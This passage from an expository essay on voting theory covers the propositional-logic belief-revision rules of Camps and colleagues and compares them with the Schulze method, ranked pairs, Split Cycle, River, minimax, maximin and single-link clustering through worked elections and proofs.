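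Better wording can't prevent this, because no prime clauses are missing. Camps and colleagues test for the problem by checking whether the procedure with the full list reaches its final degrees in a single step. If it does, every increase comes directly from the votes, through premises that can be true together. They call constraints unquestionable for a proposition if one step gives that proposition's revised degree whatever the original degrees, and simply unquestionable if this holds for every proposition and negation.

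A sufficient condition is that single clauses already cover every inference drawn from two clauses together. In the festival example, the combined inference corresponds to the clause "p or r or not-r", which is always true and contains no prime clause that includes p.

The court's law is also open to question. Suppose that the judges vote only on the act and split evenly. In the first step, not-p raises not-t to 0.5. In the second, p and not-t raise not-q to 0.5, so the court finds that the man had no intention because it can't agree on whether he did the act. The procedure needs only one step if each judge's opinions respect the law, which Camps and colleagues think is reasonable to assume for a court.

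But the conclusion isn't much more convincing when the voters are consistent. Suppose that the judges who doubt the act also vote not guilty, as the law requires. Then p and not-t both have degree 0.5 from the start, and one step leads to the same finding about intention. The premises are now compatible, but no judge holds both. The test catches inferences that depend on both a proposition and its negation, but it misses the more general weakness of the weakest-premise principle, which is that it combines opinions that belong to different people.

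Some constraints pass a weaker test. Suppose that the festival must book exactly one band. This adds two clauses, "not-p or not-q" and "not-p or not-r". An even split on Q still raises p to 0.5, but q now raises not-p to 0.5 as well, and the committee leaves all three bands undecided. In general, under constraints of this kind, if a contradiction about q supports p, then q also counts against p at least as strongly, so the group never accepts p because of the contradiction. Camps and colleagues call such constraints unquestionable when accepted. A contradiction can still turn a rejection into a tie, as it does here for P and R. After the first step alone, the committee would have rejected both and left Q undecided, which breaks the rule that it must book a band.

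Belief of this kind also limits the common method of shortening long lists by adding propositions that stand for combinations of others. Kučera and Savický show that extra propositions make a short and propagation complete list possible for the constraints that otherwise have only exponentially long equivalents. Such a list allows every inference that the full list allows, but it may allow others too. Suppose a group adds a proposition a that means "r or s". If the voters split evenly on r and express no other opinions, r raises a to 0.5, and then a and not-r raise s to 0.5. Without a, and with no other constraint linking r and s, the votes on r would not affect s.

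## Rankings and groupings: what the constraint of transitivity produces

Transitivity is the constraint that if x is preferable to y, and y to z, then x is preferable to z. The fifteen voters' majorities formed a cycle, which violates this constraint. Revising the degrees of belief to satisfy it breaks the cycle and ranks the options.

### From three options to paths

Since negating a preference gives the opposite preference, every inference has the same form. Support for x over z must be at least the smaller of the support for x over y and the support for y over z. In the fifteen-voter election, one step gives the following numbers of voters.

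| | Votes | Support through the third option | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 10 | through c: 4 | 10 |
| b over a | 5 | through c: 9 | 9 |
| b over c | 11 | through a: 5 | 11 |
| c over b | 4 | through a: 9 | 9 |
| a over c | 6 | through b: 10 | 10 |
| c over a | 9 | through b: 4 | 9 |

A second step changes nothing. The group now prefers a to b by 10 to 9, b to c by 11 to 9, and a to c by 10 to 9, so its ranking is a, b, c. The revision reversed the group's preference for c over a, which had the smallest of the three majorities.

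With more options, support for x over y can come through longer paths. A path from x to y is a chain of options that starts at x and ends at y. Each link has the support of the voters who prefer its first option to its second, whether or not they are a majority, and a path is as strong as its weakest link. The revised support for x over y is the strength of the strongest path from x to y.

To see why, suppose that a path runs from x through u and v to y, and that its links have 10, 12 and 9 supporters. One inference gives x over v support of at least 10, and the next gives x over y support of at least 9. So the revised support for x over y must be at least the strength of the strongest path from x to y. It need not be higher, because the strengths of the strongest paths already satisfy every inference. The strongest path from x to y and the strongest path from y to z join to make a path from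 x to z that is as strong as the weaker of the two. (If the joined path visits an option twice, cutting out the detour only removes links.) The revised degrees are therefore the strengths of the strongest paths, which are the lowest degrees that satisfy every inference without falling below the votes.

With ten options, the transitivity constraint has 240 clauses about three options each. The full list of prime clauses has one for every possible cycle, 1,112,028 in all. The 240 are enough because all the longer clauses follow from them by disjoint resolution. *Social choice rules driven by propositional logic* also shows that the constraint is unquestionable, so no revised preference depends on both a preference and its opposite.

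The theorem that decisions respect the constraints guarantees that the group's accepted preferences never form a cycle. Ties, however, need not be transitive. If one voter ranks three options x, z, y and another ranks them y, x, z, the group ties x with y and y with z, but prefers x to z.

### The Schulze method

Markus Schulze posted this rule to a mailing list about election methods in 1997. In his version, x beats y if the strongest path from x to y is stronger than the strongest path back, and the winners are the options that no other option beats. According to *A New Method for Finding the Schulze Winner Set* (Goto, Nakada and Fujishige, 2026), the Debian software project and some elections in the Wikimedia community use the rule.

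When every voter compares every pair of options, the revision agrees with the Schulze method except for Schulze's tie-breaking step. Many descriptions of the method measure a link by its margin, the number of voters for a preference minus the number against it, and use only links with a majority. Goto and colleagues prove that this gives the same winners. On complete ballots, a margin is twice the number of supporters minus the number of voters, so margins and supporter counts put the majority links in the same order. Links with less than half the votes never decide a comparison, because at least half the voters always support one option in a pair over the other.

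The agreement ends when ballots are incomplete. Camps and colleagues assume that a voter who lists only some of the options prefers them to all the others, and has no opinion about two options that are both missing. Suppose sixteen people vote as follows:

- six rank a, b, c
- three rank b, a, c
- two rank b, c, a
- five list only c

Option a wins both of its comparisons, by 6 to 5 against b and by 9 to 7 against c, so it is the Schulze winner when margins are used. But 11 voters prefer b to c and 7 prefer c to a, so the revision raises the support for b over a to 7. The support for a over b stays at 6, so b wins.

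The five voters who listed only c helped b against a, though they expressed no opinion about which of the two is better. Counting each of them as half a vote for a over b and half for b over a would restore a as the winner. Camps and colleagues mention this alternative but object that the voters may not have meant to declare a tie. This is fair, but electing b here seems worse than assuming a tie.

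### What the path rule guarantees

The path formula makes several properties of the rule easy to prove, including a majority principle that John H. Smith proposed in 1973. Suppose the options fall into two classes, and each member of the first beats each member of the second with the support of more than half of all voters. The ranking then places the whole first class above the second. This is because any path from the second class to the first must include a link between them that fewer than half of the voters support, whereas more than half support every direct link from the first class to the second. When the first class has one member, the principle guarantees that a Condorcet winner comes first.

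Another property is independence of clones. Clones are options that every voter ranks next to each other, as may happen with candidates from one party. Adding a clone doesn't change which of the other options win or whether any of the clones wins. A path between two options outside the group may pass through several clones, but one clone could replace them all. The links into and out of the group would keep their strength, since every voter ranks all the clones the same way against any outside option.

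The rule is also monotonic, meaning that a winner still wins if some voters move it up their ballots and change nothing else. The change can't strengthen a path that ends at the winner without repeating an option, because such a path contains no link leading away from the winner. Similarly, the change can't weaken a path that starts at the winner.

Adding voters who rank x first, however, can make x lose. These voters also rank the other options, and those preferences may strengthen a path that leads to x. *Split Cycle* (2020), which introduces a rival rule, treats this as a serious defect because a voter's clear support for x has the wrong effect.

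*The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018), Schulze's own book-length treatment, covers the Smith principle, clones and monotonicity along with many other properties.

### Finding the winners

A computer can find the strongest paths without listing every path, of which there may be a vast number. It starts with the preference table and considers the options one at a time as possible stops. For each stop z and each pair x and y, it raises the support for x over y to the smaller of the supports for x over z and z over y, if that is higher. It finishes after one pass through the options. The number of updates grows with the cube of the number of options, and is 720 for ten options.

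Goto and colleagues report that the fastest known algorithm for finding the winners uses random choices and takes an expected time of order m² log⁴ m for m options. This is not much more than the time needed to read the preference table.

Their own method repeatedly removes the weakest remaining links. After each removal, it discards any option that can be reached from another option but can no longer reach it. It stops when no links remain. In the fifteen-voter election, it first removes the links with 4, 5 and 6 supporters, which leaves the cycle of a over b, b over c and c over a. It then removes the link from c to a, which has 9 supporters. Now a can reach b and c, but neither can reach a, so a wins.

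Condorcet made a similar proposal in 1785, to drop the majority opinions with the least support until the rest are consistent. Goto and colleagues therefore read the Schulze method as a modern form of his idea. They also use their method to show that removing an option that loses to every other option never changes the winners. They present this as new, although it follows from an older result that the Schulze method ignores any option outside the smallest group whose members each beat every non-member.

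### Turning the ranking into a rating

The fifteen voters' collective ranking is a, b, c, and it would be the same if all of them had ranked the options that way. *A Continuous Rating Method for Preferential Voting. The Complete Case* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2009) shows how to give each option a number that distinguishes a narrow result from a unanimous one. With N options, ratings run from 1 for the best possible result to N for the worst, and average (N + 1)/2. Small changes in the votes cause only small changes in the ratings. If every voter prefers each option in one group to each option in another, the preferred options get the same ratings as they would if they were the only options.

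The calculation starts from the acceptabilities, which for the fifteen voters are 1/15 for a over b, 2/15 for b over c, and 1/15 for a over c. It then has three steps:

1. For each gap between neighbours in the ranking, take the smallest acceptability of any preference for an option above the gap over one below it. Here both gaps get 1/15.
2. Let the distance between two options be the largest gap between them. Here all three distances are 1/15.
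3. Start with N + 1, subtract an option's distances to the options below it, add its distances to those above it, and halve the result.

This gives 1.93 for a, 2.00 for b and 2.07 for c, which is almost a three-way tie. If the vote had been unanimous, the ratings would have been 1, 2 and 3. A simple average of each option's positions on the ballots gives 1.93 for both a and b, so it can't separate them, and in other elections it may contradict the ranking. Camps and colleagues doubt that the other main ranking methods, including ranked pairs, could support a rating with the same properties.

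### Two other ways to break a cycle

Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the majority preferences from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Split Cycle, a more recent rule by Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit, simultaneously drops the majority preference with the smallest margin in every cycle. The winners are the options that no other option defeats in the remaining preferences. With three options and no tied margins, both rules elect the same winner as the Schulze method, because there is at most one cycle.

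With five options they can differ. *Split Cycle* uses an election with the following majority preferences, listed from largest to smallest margin. The order of the last two makes no difference.

| Majority preference | Ranked pairs | Split Cycle |
|---|---|---|
| c over e | accepts | keeps |
| e over b | accepts | keeps |
| a over b | accepts | keeps |
| b over c | rejects | drops |
| c over d | accepts | keeps |
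| d over a | accepts | drops |
| e over d | accepts | drops |
| a over e | rejects | drops |
| d over b | accepts | drops |
| c over a | accepts | drops |

Ranked pairs elects c, Split Cycle leaves a and c as joint winners, and the Schulze method elects a.

The preference for d over a accounts for the difference between ranked pairs and Split Cycle. It is the weakest link in the cycle of a over b, b over c, c over d and d over a, so Split Cycle drops it. Ranked pairs keeps it, because the cycle was already broken when the procedure rejected b over c at an earlier step.

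The Schulze method elects a because the strongest path from a to c, through b, is as strong as the preference for b over c. The strongest path back, through d, is only as strong as the preference for d over a, which has a smaller margin. However, the method ranks c above b, since the path from c through e to b is stronger than the direct preference for b over c. So the argument that puts a above c relies on the premise that b is better than c, which the group ends up rejecting. This is a general weakness of the revision procedure, which measures an argument by the support for its premises without checking whether the group ends up accepting them.

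Ranked pairs avoids this problem but is vulnerable to spoilers. It would elect a if e were not an option, but adding e changes the winner to c, even though e loses to a. Split Cycle is immune to such spoilers, while the Schulze method can be affected by them, although it elects a in this example with or without e.

*Split Cycle* also objects to indirect defeats. The Schulze method can exclude an option because of a path from a rival whom no majority prefers to it, and Holliday and Pacuit find this hard to justify to the excluded option's supporters. In the milder case of the fifteen voters, c would have beaten a by 9 to 6 if b had not stood. With b in the election, the group prefers a to c, though nobody has changed their mind about those two. Split Cycle also elects a, but only by ignoring the majority for c over a, and it does not rank a above c. A full ranking that puts a over b and b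 over c must also put a over c, but choosing a winner does not require this, so the objection has more force in elections to a single post.

Split Cycle is more cautious and so leaves more ties. The Schulze and ranked pairs winners are always among the Split Cycle winners, because a direct majority that is stronger than every path back also decides the comparison of paths. In simulations of very large electorates, Split Cycle left an average of 1.03 winners with five options, 1.16 with ten and 1.62 with thirty.

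### Axioms and recent rules

Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2022), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle*, prove that Split Cycle is the only rule that meets five standard requirements, such as treating all voters and all options alike, and three more:

- A majority preference that belongs to no cycle always counts as a defeat.
- If x does not defeat y, adding a voter who ranks y above x never makes x defeat y.
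- If x defeats y, it still does so after some other options leave or the margins between other pairs shrink, as long as each voter's opinion about x and y stays the same.

The last requirement is a weak form of the independence condition in Arrow's theorem. It lets other opinions affect the decision between x and y only by strengthening the cycles around them. The Schulze method and ranked pairs both meet the first requirement and fail the second. For ranked pairs, Ding and colleagues cite only a conjectured set of axioms from Tideman's original paper. The theorem about the lowest degrees singles out the Schulze method's table of strongest paths, but it concerns degrees of belief, and its significance depends on accepting the weakest-premise principle.

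*The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025) presents River, a simpler relative of ranked pairs that Heitzig had described on a mailing list in 2004. Like ranked pairs, River accepts preferences in order of margin, but it also skips any preference against an option that has already been defeated. The accepted preferences form a tree with the winner at its root, so exactly one path leads from the winner to each other option. In the five-option election, River accepts c over e, e over b, c over d and d over a, and elects c.

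River's main advantage is that its winner never changes when someone adds an option that every voter ranks below the same rival. Such an addition can change the winners under Split Cycle, ranked pairs and the Schulze method, so people who control the agenda could exploit those methods by proposing an option that they know is worse than an existing one. *Navigating the Complexity Landscape of Nominee Selection in Schulze Voting* (2026) studies a related kind of strategy, in which each party picks one nominee, and how hard it is to compute whether a given candidate could win or is certain to win.

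When two majorities have equal margins, the result of ranked pairs may depend on which is processed first. One solution is to elect every option that wins under some order. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) restates the known results that this version is not independent of clones and that its winners are hard to compute. Using one fixed voter's ballot to break ties makes the rule independent of clones, but it gives that voter special treatment. A compromise is to let each voter's ballot break the ties in turn and elect every option that wins at least once. *Conquering the Multiverse* (2025) shows that for River, the options that win under at least one order can be found efficiently. The Schulze method doesn't need to order tied majorities, because it compares the strengths of paths and doesn't process preferences in sequence.

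*p-orderings* (2025) places ranked pairs in a family with the older Slater and Kemeny–Young rules. Each ranking receives a penalty for every majority it overrides, equal to the margin raised to a power p, and the group chooses the ranking with the lowest total penalty. When p is 0, all the penalties are equal, which gives Slater's rule. When p is 1, the penalties are the margins themselves, which gives the Kemeny–Young rule. When p is very large, the penalty for the largest overridden margin outweighs all the others combined, which gives ranked pairs.

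### Sorting things into groups

Transitivity also applies to the relation "belongs to the same group as". If x belongs with y, and y with z, then x belongs with z. Suppose ten curators sort four unsigned paintings, w, x, y and z, by painter.

| Curators | Paintings by the same painter |
|---|---|
| 4 | w and x; y and z |
| 3 | w, x and y; z alone |
| 3 | w alone; x, y and z |

Seven curators think w and x are by the same painter, six think x and y are, and seven think y and z are. The majority opinions therefore link all four paintings in a chain. But only three curators think w and y are by the same painter, three think x and z are, and none thinks w and z are.

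Like the court's clauses, each clause for this constraint contains exactly one unnegated proposition, so the group can use the one-sided rule and decide by a threshold without considering the negations. The revised degree of "x belongs with y" is again the strength of the strongest path between them. With a threshold of one half, all four paintings are attributed to the same painter, because the chain from w to z has strength 0.6. With a threshold between 0.6 and 0.7, the chain splits in the middle into two pairs, and above 0.7 each painting is in a group by itself.

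This is single-link clustering, a standard technique that puts two items in the same group if a chain of sufficiently similar neighbours connects them. It usually starts from dissimilarities, which here are 1 minus the degrees of belief. The theorem that the revised degrees are the lowest that satisfy every inference then matches the known fact that single-link clustering produces the highest dissimilarities that do not exceed the originals and never make two items more dissimilar than the larger of their dissimilarities to any third item.

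Single-link clustering is notorious for producing long, stringy groups, and the paintings example illustrates why. With a threshold of one half, it attributes w and z to the same painter, although no curator does, because the one-sided rule does not use that unanimous opinion.

Comparing each proposition with its negation does take it into account. In a chain of paintings, if each has the same painter as the next, the first and last have the same painter. If exactly one adjacent pair has different painters, so do the first and last. For example, if w and x have the same painter, and w and y have different painters, then x and y have different painters. Seven curators accept each of these premises, so the revised degree of belief against x and y belonging together is 0.7, and the degree in favour is 0.6. The group therefore separates x from y. It keeps w with x and y with z, each by 0.7 to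 0.6, and attributes the paintings to two painters.

The one-sided rule produces a single group when its threshold is low enough, but the two-sided rule may leave several groups even with a margin of zero, as it does here. If majorities separate an item from each of the others, the item stays alone, however strongly the others are linked. If every pair has more support for belonging together than for being apart, everything goes into one group. Camps and colleagues add that the two-sided rule suits missing data, because a lack of evidence that two items are alike no longer counts as evidence that they differ.

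The two-sided rule can also fail to decide. For example, three people might sort a, b and c into groups, with one putting only a and b together, another only b and c, and the third all three. Two people then support each of three opinions: a belongs with b, b belongs with c, and a is apart from c. These opinions conflict and have equal support, as in the court of three judges, so every pair stays undecided. The one-sided rule puts all three items together at any threshold below two thirds and separates them all at any threshold above it.

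## Choosing one option without ranking them all: minimax, plurality and maximin

A group can choose a winner without ranking all the options. Goto and colleagues point out that Condorcet, in 1785, asked whether a system of majority opinions contains any contradiction, and separately whether it contains one in the part that decides which candidate is best. If only the winner matters, a cycle among three losing candidates does no harm. *Choosing and Ranking. Let's Be Logical About It* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2011), an early version of *Social choice rules driven by propositional logic*, therefore drops transitivity and constrains only what makes an option the right choice.

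### Supremacy

The simplest idea is that the right choice is the option that is preferable to all the others. Camps and colleagues call such an option supreme and add a proposition "x is supreme" for each option x. There are two constraints:

- An option is supreme if and only if it is preferable to every other option.
- At least one option is supreme.

Suppose the group knows only its preference table, so it starts with no belief for or against any option's supremacy. If b is preferable to a, then a is not supreme. Belief against a's supremacy therefore rises to the number of voters who prefer b to a or the number who prefer c to a, whichever is larger. This is the worst opposition a faces from any single rival. Next, because a must be supreme if no other option is, belief in a's supremacy rises to the smallest worst opposition among the other options. Under the resulting rule, called minimax,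 the group accepts a if its worst opposition is smaller than every other option's.

Suppose that nine voters rank three options as follows.

- Four rank a, b, c.
- Three rank b, c, a.
- Two rank c, b, a.

Five voters prefer b to a, and the same five prefer c to a, so the worst opposition to a is 5. The worst opposition to b is 4, from the voters who prefer a, and the worst opposition to c is 7, from those who prefer b. Minimax elects b because its worst opposition is the smallest.

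But the ballots contain more information than the preference table. A voter who ranks a first has in effect said that a is supreme and that b and c are not. It seems sensible to use these opinions as the starting degrees, so a starts with 4 votes for and 5 against, b with 3 for and 6 against, and c with 2 for and 7 against. Here are the revised degrees with and without these starting degrees.

| | Preference table only: for / against | With first places: for / against |
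|---|---|---|
| a is supreme | 4 / 5 | 6 / 5 |
| b is supreme | 5 / 4 | 5 / 6 |
| c is supreme | 4 / 7 | 5 / 7 |

The group now elects a, which five of the nine voters rank last. In general, belief against an option stays at the number of voters who do not put it first, so the option with the most first places wins and the procedure becomes plurality voting. The French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda objected in the eighteenth century that plurality can elect an option most voters rank last, and Camps and colleagues call this outcome "quite embarrassing".

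### Why more information gives a worse rule

Anyone who prefers a to b does not put b first, so the number of voters who do not put b first is always at least as large as the worst opposition to b. Once the group counts that number, the comparisons between pairs no longer affect who wins. Because a is now supreme, the group even has to accept that a is preferable to b, by 6 to 5, although five of the nine voters think the opposite.

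The first places are not misleading in themselves and, if anything, correct an error in minimax. Six voters deny that b is the best option, four because they prefer a and two because they prefer c. Minimax puts the belief against b at 4 because it takes the larger group instead of adding the two, whereas plurality uses the correct figure of 6.

A voter who ranks b second and a voter who ranks b last both answer no to "Is b the best option?", so a procedure that answers this question accurately ignores the difference between them. Minimax does better only because it has to estimate the answer from comparisons between options, which reflect that difference. The theorem that protects consistent majority opinions cannot help b here, because majorities deny that each of a, b and c is supreme, which contradicts the constraint that one of them is.

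### Prominence

Borda's objection is about the opposition between best and worst. Camps and colleagues therefore replace supremacy with a vaguer property that they call prominence, and say only this much about it:

- An option that is preferable to every other option is prominent.
- An option to which every other option is preferable is not prominent.

If an option wins some comparisons and loses others, these constraints don't determine whether it is prominent. They also allow several options to be prominent, or none, so the group chooses the option whose prominence has the highest acceptability.

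With the first constraint alone, the weakest-premise principle gives "x is prominent" support equal to the smallest number of voters who prefer x to any one rival. Nothing counts against prominence, so this number is also the proposition's acceptability. The group elects the option whose smallest support is largest, which is the maximin rule. In the nine-voter election, the smallest supports are 4 for a, 5 for b and 2 for c, so b wins. The group accepts all three options as prominent, so only comparing their acceptabilities singles out b.

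Adding the first places changes nothing this time. Everyone who puts x first prefers x to each of its rivals, so the number of people who put x first can never exceed x's smallest support. This information spoiled minimax but does no harm here, because being prominent, unlike being supreme, does not imply beating any rival.

Writers on voting often credit maximin to Simpson (1969) and Kramer (1977). Camps and colleagues find it in a 1958 book by Duncan Black, and *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) traces it to Condorcet. When every voter compares every pair of options, support and opposition in each pair add up to the whole electorate, so maximin and minimax are the same rule.

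### Incomplete ballots and two versions of Condorcet's principle

The two rules can give different results when voters leave options off their ballots, and so can two versions of the principle that a Condorcet winner should be elected. Under the majority version, an option should be elected if more than half of all voters prefer it to each of the others. Under the margin version, it need only win each comparison among the voters who have an opinion on that pair, however few they are.

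In the earlier election with sixteen voters, six rank a, b, c, three rank b, a, c, two rank b, c, a, and five list only c. Option a beats b by 6 to 5 and c by 9 to 7. Minimax still elects b, because at most 6 voters oppose b in any comparison, while 7 prefer c to a. Maximin elects a, but it too can differ from the margin version. For example, if three voters list only a, two rank b and then a, and four list only c, then a beats b by 3 to 2 and c by 5 to 4. Maximin nevertheless elects c, because four voters prefer c to each rival and only three prefer a to b.

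Both rules satisfy the majority version. If more than half of the voters prefer x to every other option, then fewer than half oppose x in any comparison, and more than half oppose each other option in its comparison with x, so minimax chooses x. Maximin chooses x for the same reason. Camps and colleagues adopt the majority version because it is easier to combine with other desirable properties. The last example shows a reason for this choice, since only three of the nine voters prefer a to b.

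### Using both halves of the definition

It also seems natural to include the second constraint, so that being worst counts against an option. To get the belief against x's prominence, we then count the voters who prefer each rival to x and take the smallest count. A Condorcet winner is now always accepted as prominent, and an option that loses to every other option by majority is always rejected.

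The accepted option with the highest acceptability may not be the Condorcet winner. Suppose that three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. Option a is the Condorcet winner because a majority ranks it first. The prominence of a has 3 votes for it and 2 against, so its acceptability is 1. The prominence of b has 2 votes for it, from the voters who prefer b to a, and none against, because nobody prefers c to b. Its acceptability is therefore 2, and b wins.

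With three options and complete ballots, this rule is the Borda count, in which an option gets one point for every option below it on every ballot. The belief in x's prominence is the smaller of its two supports, and the belief against is the number of voters minus the larger one. The acceptability is the difference between these beliefs, so it equals x's Borda score (the sum of the two supports) minus the number of voters. The Borda scores here are 6 for a, 7 for b and 2 for c. Camps and colleagues say that their approach leaves out Borda's method, which is true with four or more options, since the rule counts only an option's best and worst comparisons. But the Borda count is well known for passing over Condorcet winners, so it isn't surprising that this rule does too.

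### Exactly one prominent option

The group can build the choice into the constraints by requiring that exactly one option is prominent, instead of picking the option with the highest acceptability. Resolution then yields new clauses. If x is preferable to all the others, x is prominent and the others are not. If x is the worst option, one of the others must be prominent. If x and y are both preferable to all the rest, the prominent option is x or y.

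Resolving two clauses that share a member can change the result, and does here, so the group can't safely stop at the short list. When Camps and colleagues worked out the full list, they noticed that nearly all of its clauses express the same idea. If every member of some set of options is preferable to every option outside it, then the prominent option is in the set. The clauses cover sets of one option, two options, all but one, and all of them. With five or more options, this leaves out the sizes between two and all but one, for no obvious reason. Camps and colleagues therefore adopt the idea for sets of every size, and call the result comprehensive prominence. For ten options it takes 6,178 clauses.

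The winners are the options whose prominence the group doesn't reject. Every set of options that leaves out y counts against y. The set's strength is the smallest number of voters who prefer x to z, over all pairs with x in the set and z outside it. The belief against y is the strength of the strongest such set, and the winners are the options with the lowest belief against them. There is always at least one winner.

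A set of options is majority-dominant if, for every member and every non-member, more than half of the voters prefer the member. Of any two such sets, one contains the other, so there is always a smallest one. It is often called the Smith set, though Benjamin Ward and I. J. Good described it earlier, in 1961 and 1971. Camps and colleagues prove that every winner under comprehensive prominence belongs to this set. A Condorcet winner, if there is one, is the set's only member and therefore the only winner. An option that a majority ranks below each of the others can never win. The voters as a group also accept that each member of a majority-dominant set is preferable to each option outside it.

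### An election that maximin gets wrong

Maximin has no such guarantee, as this example from Camps and colleagues shows. Nine voters rank four options.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | b, c, a, d |
| 2 | d, c, a, b |
| 1 | a, b, c, d |
| 1 | b, c, d, a |
| 1 | a, b, d, c |
| 1 | d, a, b, c |
| 1 | c, a, d, b |

The preference table is as follows.

| | to a | to b | to c | to d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
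| prefer a | – | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| prefer b | 3 | – | 6 | 5 |
| prefer c | 6 | 3 | – | 5 |
| prefer d | 4 | 4 | 4 | – |

Option d loses to each of the others by 5 to 4, so its smallest support is 4. Options a, b and c form a cycle in which each loses to one of the others by 6 to 3, so their smallest supports are all 3, and maximin elects d. Comprehensive prominence rejects d by 5 to 4, because the set {a, b, c} counts against it with strength 5. It leaves a, b and c undecided, which is fair because the table gives no reason to choose one over the others.

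*The Schulze Method of Voting* records two other objections to the rule, and the example illustrates both. Donald Saari objected that the rule can choose the same option when every voter reverses their ballot, as if that option were both the best and the worst. Here d wins on the original ballots with a smallest support of 4, and on the reversed ones with 5. Nicolaus Tideman objected that a party can change the result by nominating several similar candidates. Suppose a, b and c belong to one party, five voters rank all three above d, four rank all three below d, and the nine are split evenly between the orders a, b, c, then b, c, a, then c, a, b. This gives the same preference table, so d wins again, but the party would have won by 5 to 4 if it had nominated only a.

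Comprehensive prominence can reject an option like d even when the majority-dominant sets don't exclude it. Suppose there are four copies of the nine ballots, and three of the four voters who rank the options a, b, c, d move d above c. Option d now beats c by 19 to 17, so the only majority-dominant set contains all four options. Maximin still elects d, but comprehensive prominence still rejects it, by 17 to 16, since each of a, b and c is preferred to d by at least 17 voters.

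All this requires at least four options. With three options and complete ballots, if one option loses to both others, then one of those two has the support of at least half the voters in both its comparisons, so its maximin score is higher than the loser's. The case for maximin with three options is rather strong. Under many rules that always elect a Condorcet winner when one exists, a voter can get a better result by not voting. According to *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016), Hervé Moulin proved that this never happens with three options if the maximin winner is elected and ties are broken alphabetically. Brandt and colleagues prove a near converse, that any rule for three options must choose from among the maximin winners if it always elects a Condorcet winner, gives the same result when the whole electorate is duplicated, and never rewards not voting. *An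 extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) gives another set of axioms for the same rule.

Even with more options, maximin resists some spoilers. Suppose a would win without b, a majority prefers a to b, and b does not win when it stands. Then a still wins, as *Split Cycle* notes, because adding b leaves a's worst defeat unchanged and cannot make any other option's worst defeat smaller.

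### Starting again among the winners

Comprehensive prominence sometimes stops too early. Suppose there are ten copies of the nine ballots, and three voters each swap two neighbouring options so that the majorities in the cycle are no longer equal. Now a beats b by 60 to 30, b beats c by 59 to 31, and c beats a by 58 to 32, while d still loses to each of them by 50 to 40. The obvious way to break the cycle is to drop the preference for c over a, which would make a the winner, but the procedure leaves a, b and c undecided, with 40 for and 40 against each.

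The belief of 40 against a comes from the voters who put d ahead of the other three options. The belief of 40 for a combines those voters' rejection of b and c with the rejection of d by the voters who put the other three ahead of it. These two groups contradict each other about d. Camps and colleagues show that only the rejection of d can be derived without such a contradiction.

They therefore suggest eliminating the rejected options and applying the procedure again to the original preferences among the remaining ones, repeating this until no more options are eliminated. This procedure is called refined comprehensive prominence. In the example, the second round has 31 against a and 32 against each of b and c, so a wins.

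Camps and colleagues conjectured that, on complete ballots, every winner under the Schulze method also wins under the refined procedure. They had strong experimental evidence but no proof. Schulze had proved the weaker result that each winner under his method belongs to at least one set of options whose weakest preference over outsiders is as strong as possible.

The conjecture is true, and the proof needs only the strongest paths that define the Schulze method. An option's reach is the strength of the weakest of its strongest paths to the other options. With n voters, the belief against an option y under comprehensive prominence equals n minus y's reach. If a set excludes y and counts against it with strength k, then, since ballots are complete, no link into the set from outside has more than n − k supporters, so no path from y to the set is stronger than n − k. Conversely, let r be y's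 reach, and let S be the set of all options to which y has no path stronger than r. No link into S from outside has more than r supporters, so S counts against y with strength at least n − r.

Comprehensive prominence therefore selects the options with the greatest reach. This is the same as applying maximin to the table of strongest paths instead of the table of votes.

Let w be a Schulze winner and let x be an option with the greatest reach, m. The strongest path from x to w has strength at least m. Since x doesn't beat w, the strongest path from w to x is at least as strong. That path can be extended from x to any other option by a path of strength at least m, so w's reach is also at least m, and w survives the first round.

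The next round uses only the surviving options, so we must check that no strongest path between two survivors runs through an eliminated option. Every option on a strongest path between survivors can reach the survivor at its end, and from there every other option, with strength at least m. It therefore also has the greatest reach and survives. So the path strengths among the survivors do not change, w is still unbeaten, and the same argument applies in every later round.

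The refined procedure can have more winners than the Schulze method, but only when there are ties. Suppose that, of nine voters, seven prefer a to b, five prefer b to c, and five prefer c to a. Every option has a reach of 5, so the refined procedure leaves all three undecided. The Schulze method excludes b, because the strongest path from a to b has strength 7 and the strongest path from b to a has strength 5.

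If no two numbers in the preference table are equal, each round eliminates at least one option until one is left. If a round eliminated none, every option would have the same reach, m, and only one link, say from u to v, would have exactly m supporters. A path from v need not return to v, so v could reach every other option without this link. Its reach would then be greater than m, which is a contradiction. The last option left must be the Schulze winner, because Schulze winners are never eliminated.

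On complete ballots, the refined version of the new rule is the Schulze method with a few more ties. The unrefined version is also close to the Schulze method. Camps and colleagues prove that if comprehensive prominence has a single winner, that option is also the only maximin winner. On complete ballots, it must then be the only Schulze winner too. *The Schulze Method of Voting* cites random simulations from 2009 in which the Schulze method and maximin agreed in almost 99 percent of cases.

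### Where the new rule really is new

The proof uses complete ballots twice, to infer from k voters on one side that at most n − k are on the other, and to infer that at least n − r must be. Camps and colleagues give an example in which the conclusion fails without complete ballots. Of seven voters, one ranks a, b, c, one ranks b, c, a, two rank c, a, b, one lists only a, and two list only b. The preferences form a cycle, since a beats b by 4 to 3, b beats c by 4 to 2, and c beats a by 3 to 2.

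The transitivity constraint ranks the options a, b, c, with a above c because four voters prefer a to b and four prefer b to c. Comprehensive prominence elects b. Three voters prefer b to a and four prefer b to c, so the support for b's prominence is 3, the smaller of the two counts. Any set of preferences that counts against b includes one with only 2 supporters, since two voters prefer a to c and two prefer c to b.

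Camps and colleagues take this as evidence that a good method for ranking options need not be a good method for choosing one. They have a point about the constraints, since a group that only wants a winner has no reason to infer a over c from a over b and b over c. But it is hard to be confident that b is the better choice here, because a majority of all seven voters prefers a to b. Only two voters put a over c, which helps b, but that number is low partly because the two voters who listed only b gave no opinion about a and c.

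## Combining approval with preference

A rule that only compares options can pick the best of a poor field without showing that the field is poor. Approval voting avoids comparisons by having each voter mark every option they find acceptable, and the option with the most marks wins. Brams and Sanver (2006) point out in *Voting Systems That Combine Approval and Preference* that rankings and approvals are different kinds of information, and neither can be derived from the other. A group that collects both may find that they conflict.

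### The favourite that most voters reject

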